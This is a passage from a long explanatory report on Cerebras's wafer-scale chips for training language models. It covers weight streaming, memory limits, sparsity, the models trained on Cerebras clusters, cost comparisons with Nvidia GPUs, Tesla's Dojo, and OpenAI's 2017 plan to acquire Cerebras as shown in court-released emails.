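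The method also means that the number of processors doesn't have to grow with the size of the model. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a small amount of additional data, needs storage for all the weights but relatively little arithmetic. With the usual recipe, the 70-billion-parameter model occupies at least fourteen H100s even for a short job, whereas it can run on a single CS-3 with a large enough store. Feldman, the head of Cerebras, told The Next Platform that engineers can also look for an error on one machine while the rest of the cluster does other work, then move the corrected model back to the full cluster.

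### Activations and long passages

The batch has to be large enough that computing on it takes at least as long as streaming in the weights, but its activations also have to fit on the wafer. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Storing only the input of each layer, at 2 bytes per number, takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 MB per token. For the required batch of 67,000 tokens, that comes to 87 GB, twice the memory on a WSE-3.

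The two requirements conflict for GPT-3. Hall and colleagues calculate that its batch of 3.2 million tokens produces 7.5 TB of activations, counting one set per layer. These would fill the combined memory of 192 CS-2s, leaving no room for other data. But each wafer would have fewer than 17,000 tokens, a third of what it needs to run at its peak dense rate. Using few enough wafers to give each one enough tokens would leave too little memory for the activations.

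Micro-batches, a common remedy on GPUs, don't help here, because the weights would have to stream in again for each one. Recomputing some of the activations saves memory, but the weights then have to stream in a third time. Cerebras's software can also move activations off the wafer and bring them back later, as Lie's description of MemoryX shows. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one layer's activations for 67,000 tokens take up 1.1 GB, and its weights take up 1.75 GB. Moving the activations out during the forward pass would therefore add more than 60 percent to the traffic, although in the opposite direction to the weights.

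Measurements on a real machine partly match these calculations. In *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale* (2024), Zhang, Parikh and colleagues trained models with 256 million to 20 billion parameters on a CS-2, using passages of 2,048 tokens. Batch size hardly affected speed for most of the models, as the formula predicts, since even 128 passages contain 262,000 tokens, five times the WSE-2's minimum. The largest model slowed down with large batches, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to saturated memory bandwidth on the chip. Lack of memory space may also have contributed, because the layer inputs for 128 passages would need about 140 GB and the wafer has only 40 GB.

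Long passages make the memory problem worse. If the cluster uses only data parallelism, each passage has to stay on one wafer because of attention. A passage of 128,000 tokens would produce 168 GB of activations in the 70-billion-parameter model. But long passages also make it easier to hide the time spent streaming weights, because attention adds arithmetic without requiring more weights. GPU clusters can divide a long passage among several GPUs. Wafers could do something similar, and Hall and colleagues describe ways to combine weight streaming with tensor or pipeline parallelism. Cerebras chose not to, because the wafers would then have to exchange activations as well, and the software would lose much of its simplicity.

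### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This adds parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic.

For weight streaming it is an awkward combination. In a large batch, nearly every expert will have some tokens to process, so MemoryX has to send all the weights. The arithmetic, however, depends only on the weights that each token uses. The minimum batch therefore becomes

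B ≥ (F/W) × (total parameters / parameters used per token).

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. This 18-to-1 ratio raises the minimum from 67,000 tokens per wafer to 1.2 million, so a batch of 60 million tokens could keep only about 50 wafers busy, instead of 900. The activations of 1.2 million tokens would also far exceed the wafer's memory. On GPU clusters, programmers usually place the experts on different GPUs and send the tokens to them. This also creates heavy traffic, but the weights do not have to move for every batch.

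### Weights that are zero

Cerebras expected sparsity to make training much faster. MemoryX can skip sending weights that are zero, and the cores spend no time on them because they only start a calculation when a weight arrives. James calculates that with 90 percent of the weights at zero, a WSE-2 with a raw rate of 5.8 petaflops would do the work of one with 58 petaflops.

The actual gain would be smaller. The cores still have to add up their partial sums, however many weights are zero. Adding wafers leaves each one with a smaller batch, so this fixed work takes up a larger share of its time. Zeros can also be unevenly distributed, which gives some rows of cores more work than others. MemoryX reduces this imbalance by sorting the rows of the matrix by their number of non-zero weights and distributing them evenly. Each remaining weight also needs an index. If the index takes 2 bytes on the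 link, as it does in the store, leaving out 90 percent of the weights reduces the forward traffic by only 80 percent. The minimum batch for the forward pass would then double.

It is less clear whether a large language model can learn as well with most of its weights fixed at zero. Hall and colleagues cite *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which showed that some networks can lose 90 percent of their weights without becoming less accurate. But its method requires training the full network first to identify which weights to remove, so it doesn't make the original training run cheaper. Cerebras needs a model that is sparse for most of its training and still ends up as good as a dense one.

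Much of the machine's value for money depends on how much sparsity speeds up training. The Next Platform estimated in 2024 that a cluster of 2,048 CS-3s would cost up to $6 billion, or about $23 million per exaflop (1,000 petaflops) of sparse arithmetic, compared with $50 million per dense exaflop for Nvidia's H100 systems. It concluded that sparsity would have to make a Cerebras machine at least five times faster to match the H100's dense rate for the same money. That conclusion assumes that the Cerebras machine's dense rate is one-tenth of its sparse rate. With the factor of eight that Xie and colleagues inferred, the required speedup is just under four. Both figures are approximate because Cerebras had not published its prices, but either way, a customer training an ordinary dense model would have paid several times as much as with H100s for the same peak arithmetic.

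### Keeping the weights on the wafer

Cerebras uses weight streaming because its wafers have little memory, and researchers have used simulations to look for better wafer-scale designs. *Theseus* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a program from Peking University that searches through possible chips. The program varies the size and number of cores, the memory and the connections, rejects designs that would break limits on area, power, yield or mechanical stress, and estimates how fast the rest would run language models. In its simulations, the best designs trained models up to 62.8 percent faster than a GPU cluster and up to 73.7 percent faster than existing wafer-scale designs. The best designs often did not fill the wafer, and poor choices could make a design tens of times slower.

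*WATOS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a new training method with weight streaming. The simulated wafer has 56 separate dies mounted close together, each with 70 GB of DRAM beside it. The total of 3.9 TB is about 90 times the memory of a WSE-3, so the weights, gradients and optimiser data of a 70-billion-parameter model can all stay on the wafer. The program divides the model among the dies with tensor and pipeline parallelism. In a pipeline, the dies that hold the first layers must store activations for longer and tend to run out of memory, so the program moves some of their data to dies with free memory. It also chooses which activations to recompute and assigns dies that are near each other to work together.

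On this simulated wafer, the method's throughput was 1.53 times that of weight streaming. The paper's abstract describes this figure as an average over several models, but its results section describes it as a maximum. The average seems more plausible, because the paper also reports an improvement of up to 187 percent for small batches and short passages. Streaming should do worst in those cases, since there is little arithmetic to do while the weights move. Wang and colleagues also tested moving data off the wafer over a link of 160 gigabytes per second, close to the CS-3's 150. On average this took 2.2 times as long as recomputing activations, which suggests that moving activations off a Cerebras wafer could be slow too.

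A simulation like this can isolate the effect of the training method, because both methods run on the same simulated hardware under the same assumptions. It can't show how fast a real WSE-3 would be, because the simulated wafer has much more memory and the researchers wrote their own version of weight streaming instead of using Cerebras's software. They also used a neural network to predict how long many operations would take. Real machines have faults, delays and software problems that a simulation may leave out.

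The WATOS method would not work on today's WSE, which doesn't have enough memory to hold a large model's weights. It could become relevant to Cerebras if the company succeeds in stacking DRAM on the wafer, as it plans to do for the CS-6. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras presented the stacked memory as a way to stay ahead in inference. But with enough of it, a wafer could also hold the weights throughout training, and the link to MemoryX would no longer impose a minimum batch size.

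## What has been trained on wafer-scale machines, and how did they compare with GPUs?

Developers have used Cerebras machines to train language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest complete run with published details used at most 64 machines and needed about as much arithmetic as training a model Meta released in 2023. Independent measurements are rare, but the most useful one suggests that a Cerebras CS-2 trains about as fast as 14 A100s, the Nvidia GPUs of the same generation.

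### Models trained on Cerebras clusters

Cerebras's first customers were mostly research laboratories and drug companies. In June 2022 the company showed that a single CS-2 could train a language model with 20 billion parameters, a record for one device at the time. Complete training runs on clusters followed in 2023.

Cerebras released the first family of models, Cerebras-GPT, in spring 2023. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Andromeda, a cluster of 16 CS-2s. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had found to give the best model for a fixed amount of arithmetic. The largest averaged 57.0 percent on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, slightly ahead of two models of similar size trained on GPUs, Pythia 12B (56.2 percent) and OPT 13B (55.6 percent). Dey and colleagues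 expected Meta's LLaMA 13B to do better because it was trained on four times as many tokens. Scores like these depend mainly on the data and the training recipe, so they show only that a wafer-scale cluster could complete an ordinary training run and produce a normal model.

Most of the larger models came from Abu Dhabi. In July 2023 G42, a technology group based there, agreed to pay about $100 million for Condor Galaxy 1, the first of a planned series of Cerebras clusters. G42's subsidiary Inception and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) then worked with Cerebras on Jais, a family of Arabic-English models. In *Jais and Jais-chat*, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) explain that they could collect only 72 billion tokens of Arabic, including machine translations, which was too little for the first model's 13 billion parameters. They repeated some of the Arabic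 and added English and code to reach 395 billion tokens, then trained the model on 16 CS-2s. A version with 30 billion parameters was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, according to Cerebras (2024).

*Jais 2* (2026) describes the largest of these models, with 70 billion parameters. The model's developers trained it from scratch on 624 billion tokens of Arabic and about 1.6 trillion tokens of other text, mathematics and code, using up to 64 CS-2s. They switched to Nvidia A100s and H100s for the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and the training program rewards the better ones.

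| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Machines | Training arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 16 CS-2s | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Jais 13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 395 billion | 16 CS-2s | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Jais 30B (version 3) | 2024 | 30 billion | 1.3 trillion | – | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Jais 2 70B | 2026 | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | up to 64 CS-2s | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |

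The first figure in the last column comes from Dey and colleagues, and the others follow from the formula 6 × N × D.

Condor Galaxy 1 and 2 have 64 CS-2s each. When Cerebras introduced the CS-3 in March 2024, it said a third cluster, with 64 CS-3s, was under construction. Cerebras rates the three clusters at 4, 4 and 8 exaflops, but these are sparse rates. At the dense rates estimated earlier, the three clusters total about 2 exaflops, the same as some 2,000 H100s. In the same announcement, Cerebras listed other models that developers had trained on Condor Galaxy, including the medical model Med42, the programming model Crystal-Coder-7B and the 3-billion-parameter general model BTLM-3B-8K.

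### How the runs compare with the largest models

OpenAI released GPT-4 a few weeks before Cerebras-GPT came out. OpenAI has not published how much arithmetic the training took, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 900 times as much as for Cerebras-GPT 13B. In 2024 Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 160 times as much as the 30-billion-parameter Jais took. Jais 2 70B took slightly more arithmetic than LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023. By July 2025 the largest models took far more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 500 times as much as Jais 2.

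Cerebras said in its 2026 share prospectus that it and its partners had trained some of the largest models in the industry. None of the complete training runs with published details produced a model that large, although customers may have trained larger ones in private. The sizes of the published models also depended partly on how many machines customers bought, so they don't show how large a model a bigger cluster could have trained.

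The clusters seem to have scaled well up to the sizes used. With weight streaming, a WSE-2 needs about 50,000 tokens per batch to run at its peak, and every run with a published batch size stayed above that. Cerebras-GPT 13B used 92,000 tokens per wafer at first and 138,000 later. The first Jais model used about 430,000 per wafer. Jais 2 70B, spread over 64 machines, began with 123,000 per wafer and later doubled the batch. *Jais 2*, whose developers include Cerebras staff, reports that 64 machines ran close to 64 times as fast as one.

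However, memory must have been tight. Storing the inputs to Jais 2's 68 layers for 123,000 tokens takes about 120 GB, three times the memory of a WSE-2. The software must therefore have moved some activations off the wafer, recomputed them, or split each wafer's share of the batch into smaller portions.

### A trillion parameters on one machine

Cerebras (2024) announced in December that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had run the first training steps of a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3, which Cerebras had connected to an external store of 55 TB. The model's error fell during these steps. The researchers then ran the job on two machines and on 16 without changing the code. Sixteen machines ran 15.3 times as fast as one, or 96 percent of a perfect speedup.

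The demonstration tested the memory system and the software but did not produce a finished model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a complete training run would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if they always ran at their estimated dense peak, sixteen CS-3s would need about 15 years, and a single machine would need more than 240 years.

Cerebras said that training a model of this size would normally require thousands of GPUs. Finishing the run in a reasonable time would require that many, but it would also take a great many CS-3s. Starting a run takes far fewer GPUs. Kundu and colleagues calculate that 42 of Nvidia's B200s have enough memory for a trillion parameters at 8 bytes each. At the more usual 16 bytes, it would take about 84. Sandia's researchers did avoid having to divide the model among those GPUs, which saves real effort for a small team that wants to try out a very large model.

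Sandia also has its own test system, Kingfisher, which started with four of a planned eight CS-3s, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, paid for it. Sandia wants to use it to develop models on secure data from the three American weapons laboratories.

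### Measured speed on a CS-2

Zhang and colleagues timed models built like GPT-3 on the University of Southern California's own CS-2. They trained the models on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of English writing, and used the measured speed to project how long one pass over all 211 million texts would take. The projections ranged from 157 hours for a model with 256 million parameters to about 7,600 hours, or more than ten months, for one with 20 billion.

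These projections allow an estimate of utilisation, which Zhang and colleagues did not report. The 13-billion-parameter model would need 4,939 hours, which implies that the machine processed 11.9 texts per second. If each text filled the maximum of 2,048 tokens, that is about 24,300 tokens per second. Multiplying by 6 × 13 billion FLOP per token gives 1.9 petaflops, or 25 percent of the CS-2's dense peak of 7.5 petaflops. The same calculation gives 25 percent for the 20-billion-parameter model and about 16 percent for the smallest model. Including attention would raise the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model by about one percentage point.

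Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limited all these models at a batch size of 128 texts, as one would expect given a wafer's very fast memory. But the cores delivered only a quarter of their peak rate, so other overheads must have taken up much of the time.

Training was much slower with small batches. Zhang and colleagues also trained BERT, a small model for classifying text, on film reviews cut to 128 tokens. One pass over the data took 29.7 seconds with batches of 128 reviews and 4.2 seconds with batches of 2,048. The smaller batch has only about 16,000 tokens, a third of what weight streaming needs to reach peak speed. But BERT could fit on the wafer, so the delay may have come from other fixed overhead in each update.

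The study did not include a GPU, but the CS-2 can be roughly compared with the A100s Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. Meta needed 1.7 million GPU hours for 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so each A100 averaged about 137 teraflops, or 44 percent of its peak. At 1.9 petaflops, the CS-2 did the work of about 14 A100s. This comparison favors Cerebras in one respect, because Meta's GPUs lost time communicating across a large cluster and the CS-2 worked alone. But later versions of Cerebras's software may be faster than the one the university used.

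The Next Platform estimated in 2024 that a CS-2 cost about $2.5 million. Kundu and colleagues put the price of a server with eight H100s, which are much faster than A100s, at $350,000. Two of these servers would cost less than a third as much as a CS-2 and, at 40 percent utilisation, do more than three times as much work.

### Comparisons on paper

Kundu and colleagues compared the CS-3 with newer GPUs. They combined peak rates from published specifications with estimated prices, and did not run any models. They compared whole racks because one wafer has far more silicon than one GPU. In 16-bit arithmetic, two CS-3s had 2.3 times the peak rate of 24 B200s. After adjusting for power and price, Kundu and colleagues put the B200s ahead by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the number format.

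The 250 petaflops for the two CS-3s and the 4.5 petaflops per B200 GPU are sparse rates, while the H100 figure is dense. The B200's sparse rate is twice its dense rate, whereas Xie and colleagues inferred a factor of eight for the WSE-3. The table below uses these factors to put all three on a dense basis. The CS-2's published rates also differ by a factor of about eight. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of the order in which models should see their training texts, gives a peak of 62.5 "AI" petaflops for the CS-2, compared with the 7.5 that Zhang and colleagues list.

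| Rack | Estimated price | Power | Rate used in the comparison | Dense rate | Dense petaflops per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 CS-3s | $5 million | 46 kW | 250 petaflops | 31 petaflops | 6 |
| 32 H100s | $1.4 million | 41.6 kW | 32 petaflops | 32 petaflops | 23 |
| 24 B200s | $1.5 million | 42.9 kW | 108 petaflops | 54 petaflops | 36 |

On this basis, the B200s provide about six times as much arithmetic for the money as the CS-3s. The CS-3s also do slightly less arithmetic per watt than the older H100s. Sparse models could change the result. Higher utilisation could also make up some of the gap for the wafers if GPUs spent most of their time waiting for each other, but Meta's A100s reached 44 percent of their peak in a full training run, while the CS-2 in California reached 25 percent.

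Companies usually compare training hardware using MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They train the same models to the same accuracy and report how long it took, and competitors review the results. Nvidia has entered every round and Google has entered many, but Cerebras had no result in any round published up to the end of 2025.

Cerebras says in its prospectus that many customers have reached a "time-to-solution" in training more than 10 times shorter than with leading GPU systems of the same generation, but it does not specify the models or the number of GPUs. By the estimate above, a CS-2 is about 14 times as fast as one A100 but less than twice as fast as a standard server with eight of them. A tenfold gain is therefore plausible for a customer who would otherwise have used one or two GPUs. "Time-to-solution" could also include the weeks that engineers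 spend dividing a model among GPUs, which Cerebras's software makes unnecessary. In either case, the claim would not show that a wafer-scale cluster trains ten times as fast as a GPU cluster of similar cost.

### Could 2,048 machines train Llama 2 70B in a day?

When Cerebras launched the CS-3, it claimed that a cluster of 2,048 machines could train Llama 70B from scratch in one day. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts wafer-scale AI training chip with 4T transistors* (2024) compared this with the 1.7 million GPU hours used to train the original model.

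The claim is arithmetically plausible. Performing 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a day requires a sustained 9.7 exaflops. This is about 4 percent of the cluster's published sparse peak of 256 exaflops, or about 30 percent of its dense peak if that is one-eighth as high. At 25 percent of that dense peak, the utilisation estimated for the California CS-2, the run would take 29 hours.

The batch size is a bigger obstacle. Given the speed of the links that carry the weights, the run would need batches of about 65 million tokens to finish in a day. Llama 2's batches contained 4 million tokens, divided into about 1,000 passages of 4,096 tokens each. Each passage has to stay on one wafer, so with Meta's original settings about half of the 2,048 machines would have been idle.

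Jais 2 is a useful guide to a reasonable batch size because its largest model is the same size as the one in the one-day run. Its developers measured how much the gradients varied between samples of text, which indicates when a larger batch stops being worthwhile. They chose batches of 1,920 passages of 8,192 tokens, or 15.7 million tokens. That is a quarter of what the one-day run would need, and it is fewer passages than the run would have machines. A model trained with batches of 65 million tokens might be worse after 2 trillion tokens, or need more tokens to become as good. Cerebras has not published a run that tests this.

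The comparison with Meta also involves very different amounts of hardware. Over the month or so of training that The Next Platform reported, Meta's 1.7 million GPU hours work out at about 2,400 A100s, so Meta can't have used all of its 16,000-GPU system for this model. Those 2,400 A100s have a dense peak of about 0.75 exaflops, while the Cerebras cluster would have about 32. Cerebras was therefore promising to finish in a thirtieth of the time with about 43 times as much peak compute.

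Cerebras has not announced a training cluster of 2,048 machines. In May 2026 it told investors that it had more than 100 exaflops of computing power in operation. At the CS-3's published 125 petaflops, 100 exaflops equals 800 machines, and some of them were running finished models for customers. The claim of near-perfect scaling rests on clusters of up to 64 machines, the largest with published results. A cluster of 2,048 would be 32 times larger.

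In the same announcement, Cerebras made the more modest claim that four CS-3s could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in a day. At 25 percent of their dense peak, they could process about 3 billion tokens in that time, which is plenty for many fine-tuning jobs.

### Who paid for the machines

G42 and MBZUAI, two related customers in Abu Dhabi, provided most of Cerebras's revenue while it was selling machines for training. G42 accounted for 85 percent of the company's $290 million in revenue in 2024. In 2025, MBZUAI accounted for 62 percent of its $510 million in revenue and G42 for 24 percent. All other customers together spent about $44 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025. These figures include machines and services for inference as well as training.

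The same organisations also helped to develop the largest published models, so almost all the evidence from large runs comes from Cerebras and its main customers. They had a shared interest in the project's success, though this doesn't make the training results wrong. The first Jais paper lists Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, among its authors.

G42's investment in Cerebras delayed the company's plans to go public. Cerebras filed for an offering in September 2024, while the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was reviewing G42's stake. The committee examines foreign investments for national security risks, and American officials had been concerned about G42's past ties to Chinese technology companies. Cerebras obtained clearance in March 2025. It withdrew the filing that October, shortly after raising $1.1 billion from private investors, and filed again in 2026. Its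 shares began trading on May 14, 2026.

### Tesla's Dojo

The carmaker Tesla also built a wafer-sized system for training, but from separate dies. It presented the project, called Dojo, in August 2021. Dojo was meant to use large amounts of video recorded on the road to train the neural networks that drive Tesla's cars.

Dojo's basic unit was the training tile. TSMC mounted 25 tested 645 mm² dies in a five-by-five grid on a wafer-sized carrier. Tesla specified a peak of 9 petaflops, 11 GB of SRAM and a power draw of 15 kilowatts for each tile. Its peak speed was slightly higher than a WSE-2's, with about a third as much silicon and the same 7 nm generation of manufacturing.

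Each edge of a tile could also carry 9 terabytes per second to the outside, for a total of 36, which is 240 times the rate of the CS-3's external link. Tesla could therefore place tiles side by side and use them as one larger grid, with the model divided among them. Additional memory sat on separate cards at the edges of the grid. Tesla planned to combine 120 tiles into a machine it called an ExaPOD, with a peak of about 1.1 exaflops.

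Tesla began producing Dojo hardware in July 2023, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the company would spend more than $1 billion on the project by the end of 2024. Tesla also kept buying GPUs, and by the end of 2024 it had installed about 50,000 H100s at its Texas factory, with the same total peak computing speed as 45 Dojo ExaPODs.

Musk closed the project in August 2025. Its leader, Peter Bannon, left the company, and about 20 members of the team had already moved to a start-up called DensityAI. Musk called the planned second generation "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla was already designing the AI5 and AI6 chips for its cars and robots, and he expected them to be good enough for training too. He did not want to divide the company's engineers between those chips and a separate design for training.

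In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would resume work on a third generation, Dojo 3, because the AI5 chip's design was in good shape. He said the new system would be for computing in space. When he closed the original project, he had described Dojo 3 as many AI6 chips on a single board, so it may not use wafer-sized tiles.

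## Why did OpenAI want exclusive access to Cerebras chips in 2017?

OpenAI's founders tried to get Cerebras's chips in the summer of 2017, two years before Cerebras had a working system. OpenAI was then a non-profit lab with 55 employees and 600 GPUs. Its founders believed that progress in AI depended on how quickly a lab could run its largest experiments, and they couldn't afford to match Google's GPU stock. They hoped that a much better chip, available only to them, would more than make up the difference.

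Most of the evidence comes from emails released because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. OpenAI (2024) published some of the emails, with passages blacked out, to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with messages from the court filings, including some about Cerebras that OpenAI left out.

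### Why speed mattered

On June 12, 2017, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk the first of his fortnightly updates. He wrote that a lab can use computing power to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments at once, and he attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly.

Sutskever explained that a large cluster had previously been useful only for running more experiments. A single experiment could not use many machines at once, so a university lab could compete with Google. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of GPUs for one experiment, which let them run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive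 way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

In February 2016, Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters were well worth having but mattered less than powerful ideas. The work on combining GPUs and OpenAI's own project to play the video game Dota 2, in which a single experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, seem to have changed his mind.

Sutskever developed the argument in a July 12 memo titled "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people at a very broad range of tasks. He claimed that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, and he attributed this to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of the details and can't improve it step by step, and if it takes less time, they choose a bigger model. The speed of the hardware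 would therefore determine the size of the models that lead to breakthroughs. A lab with a machine ten times as fast could work on models that need ten times the arithmetic, while its rivals would have to wait for better hardware.

The rule did not last, and labs later accepted much longer runs for their most important models. Meta trained Llama 2 70B for about a month. A lab willing to wait several weeks can partly make up for slower chips, so it has less reason to pay a high price for the fastest ones.

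### The July memo

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. He put Facebook's AI lab at 15,000 to 20,000. These were an outsider's guesses, although he had worked at Google before joining OpenAI.

He wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. That comes to about $2,700 for each additional GPU. At the same price, matching Google Brain would have cost about $270 million. OpenAI's 2017 revenue, mostly donations, was about $33 million, according to a tax return listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

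The memo's other proposal was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Sutskever discussed two options. A chip designer, whose name OpenAI blacked out, had offered to build a card with four chips within two years. Sutskever thought the card would match the third-generation TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks, and that enough of these cards would put OpenAI almost level with Google. He considered the Cerebras design far better than both. If the Cerebras chips were real, he wrote, exclusive access "would put us far ahead of the competition". Exclusivity was essential because Google could outspend OpenAI on any chip that both could buy.

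The published text doesn't explain what made the Cerebras design better, but the argument about speed suggests a reason. A GPU cluster runs an experiment faster only if programmers can divide the work among many chips, which was new and difficult in 2017. A wafer-scale chip promised a similar gain on one device. Its small memory would not have seemed a serious drawback, because models were still small. Sutskever's example of successful scaling was a Facebook experiment that trained an image classifier with about 25 million parameters on 256 GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, training that classifier takes 0.4 GB of memory before activations, and the first WSE would have 18 GB.

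Such a lead might not have lasted long, because Sutskever himself expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year. At that pace, competitors whose chips were 100 times slower would catch up in two years unless Cerebras improved its designs just as quickly.

### From a reverse merger to Tesla

Brockman discussed the idea with Musk the next day. He texted Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, that they had talked about "the reverse merger idea a bit". In a reverse merger, a company usually merges into another, often one listed on a stock exchange, and its owners end up controlling the combined business. Cerebras was not listed, and Brockman did not explain what he meant. He may have meant that OpenAI would merge into Cerebras and take control of it. OpenAI could not sell shares because it was a non-profit, but the combined company could have.

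According to Brockman's message, Musk had also said that a non-profit was the right choice at first but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On July 20, Sutskever sent Musk an update listing three upcoming tasks: designing the for-profit structure, negotiating merger terms with Cerebras, and doing more due diligence (the checks a buyer makes before a deal).

On July 21 Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become an "AI research + hardware for-profit" in 2018, and become a government project at an unspecified date. The hardware part very probably referred to Cerebras. Brockman didn't name the company, but the update about merger terms had gone out the day before.

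The founders then spent several weeks negotiating over who would own and control the new company. According to Zilis's notes from late August, Brockman and Sutskever felt confident about building the software but not the hardware, which they hoped Musk would spend time on. They also wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much.

In early September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that Musk get 51.2 percent of the shares and that they and Altman get 11 percent each. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors, while the other three founders would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On September 15 his staff registered a company for the purpose.

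On September 20 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. Their main concern was that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. They also questioned Altman's motives and his wish to be chief executive. They raised Cerebras among their smaller concerns. Sutskever had the strong impression that if they bought Cerebras, they would do so through Tesla. He asked why OpenAI shouldn't buy it instead, since Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

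In the full email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, Sutskever objected to the idea of Tesla buying Cerebras. He didn't say who had proposed it, though Musk is the obvious candidate. News reports later described this passage differently. Data Center Dynamics wrote that OpenAI would have partnered with Tesla under the plan, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI execs mused over Cerebras acquisition in 2017* credited Sutskever with suggesting Tesla as the buyer.

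Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He told them to either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying. "Discussions are over," he wrote. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

### Why there was no deal

The emails show that OpenAI's leaders planned merger talks with Cerebras, that Musk knew about them, and that the negotiations over the for-profit company broke down on September 20. They don't show why the merger never happened. Tom's Hardware notes that the legal filings give no reason, and Data Center Dynamics could not determine how far the talks went. The published correspondence comes from OpenAI's side, so it doesn't show whether Cerebras's owners wanted to sell, or at what price.

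The dispute over control is the most likely immediate cause. According to the July memo, the hardware plan would need large amounts of capital, which the for-profit company was supposed to raise. Once the founders returned to the non-profit structure, they had no obvious way to pay for a chip company. Musk's contributions were far too small. He testified in 2026 that he had given OpenAI $38 million in total, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

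OpenAI remained interested in special hardware after the talks ended. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever thanked Musk for having pushed the lab to build custom hardware. At the end of January, Brockman put custom AI hardware first among three things OpenAI had to build in the next three years. In March, Zilis told Musk that Sutskever and a colleague were still spending a lot of time with Cerebras. Lack of money therefore seems a better explanation than the quarrel for why OpenAI did not return to the merger later.

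Musk shared the fear of Google that had motivated the plan. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he proposed attaching it to Tesla, which could give it a billion-dollar budget. The others refused, and he left the board in February. By December Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google's data centres to Microsoft's. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and raised the money it needed from Microsoft and other investors.

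### The testimony of 2026

The merger plan came up again when Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He sought up to $134 billion in damages and the removal of both men from their posts.

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified on May 4. According to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*, he acknowledged that he had argued for OpenAI to acquire or merge with Cerebras. He also disclosed that he had owned Cerebras shares, including while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips. Musk's lawyers asked whether he saw a conflict of interest. Brockman answered that he had told colleagues about the investment but not Musk directly, and added that Musk was "sometimes hard to get a hold of".

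Altman also had a personal interest in Cerebras. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he invested in the company in its early years, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he still held a stake when he testified in May. His stake mattered more by then because OpenAI had agreed in January to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras (OpenAI, 2026).

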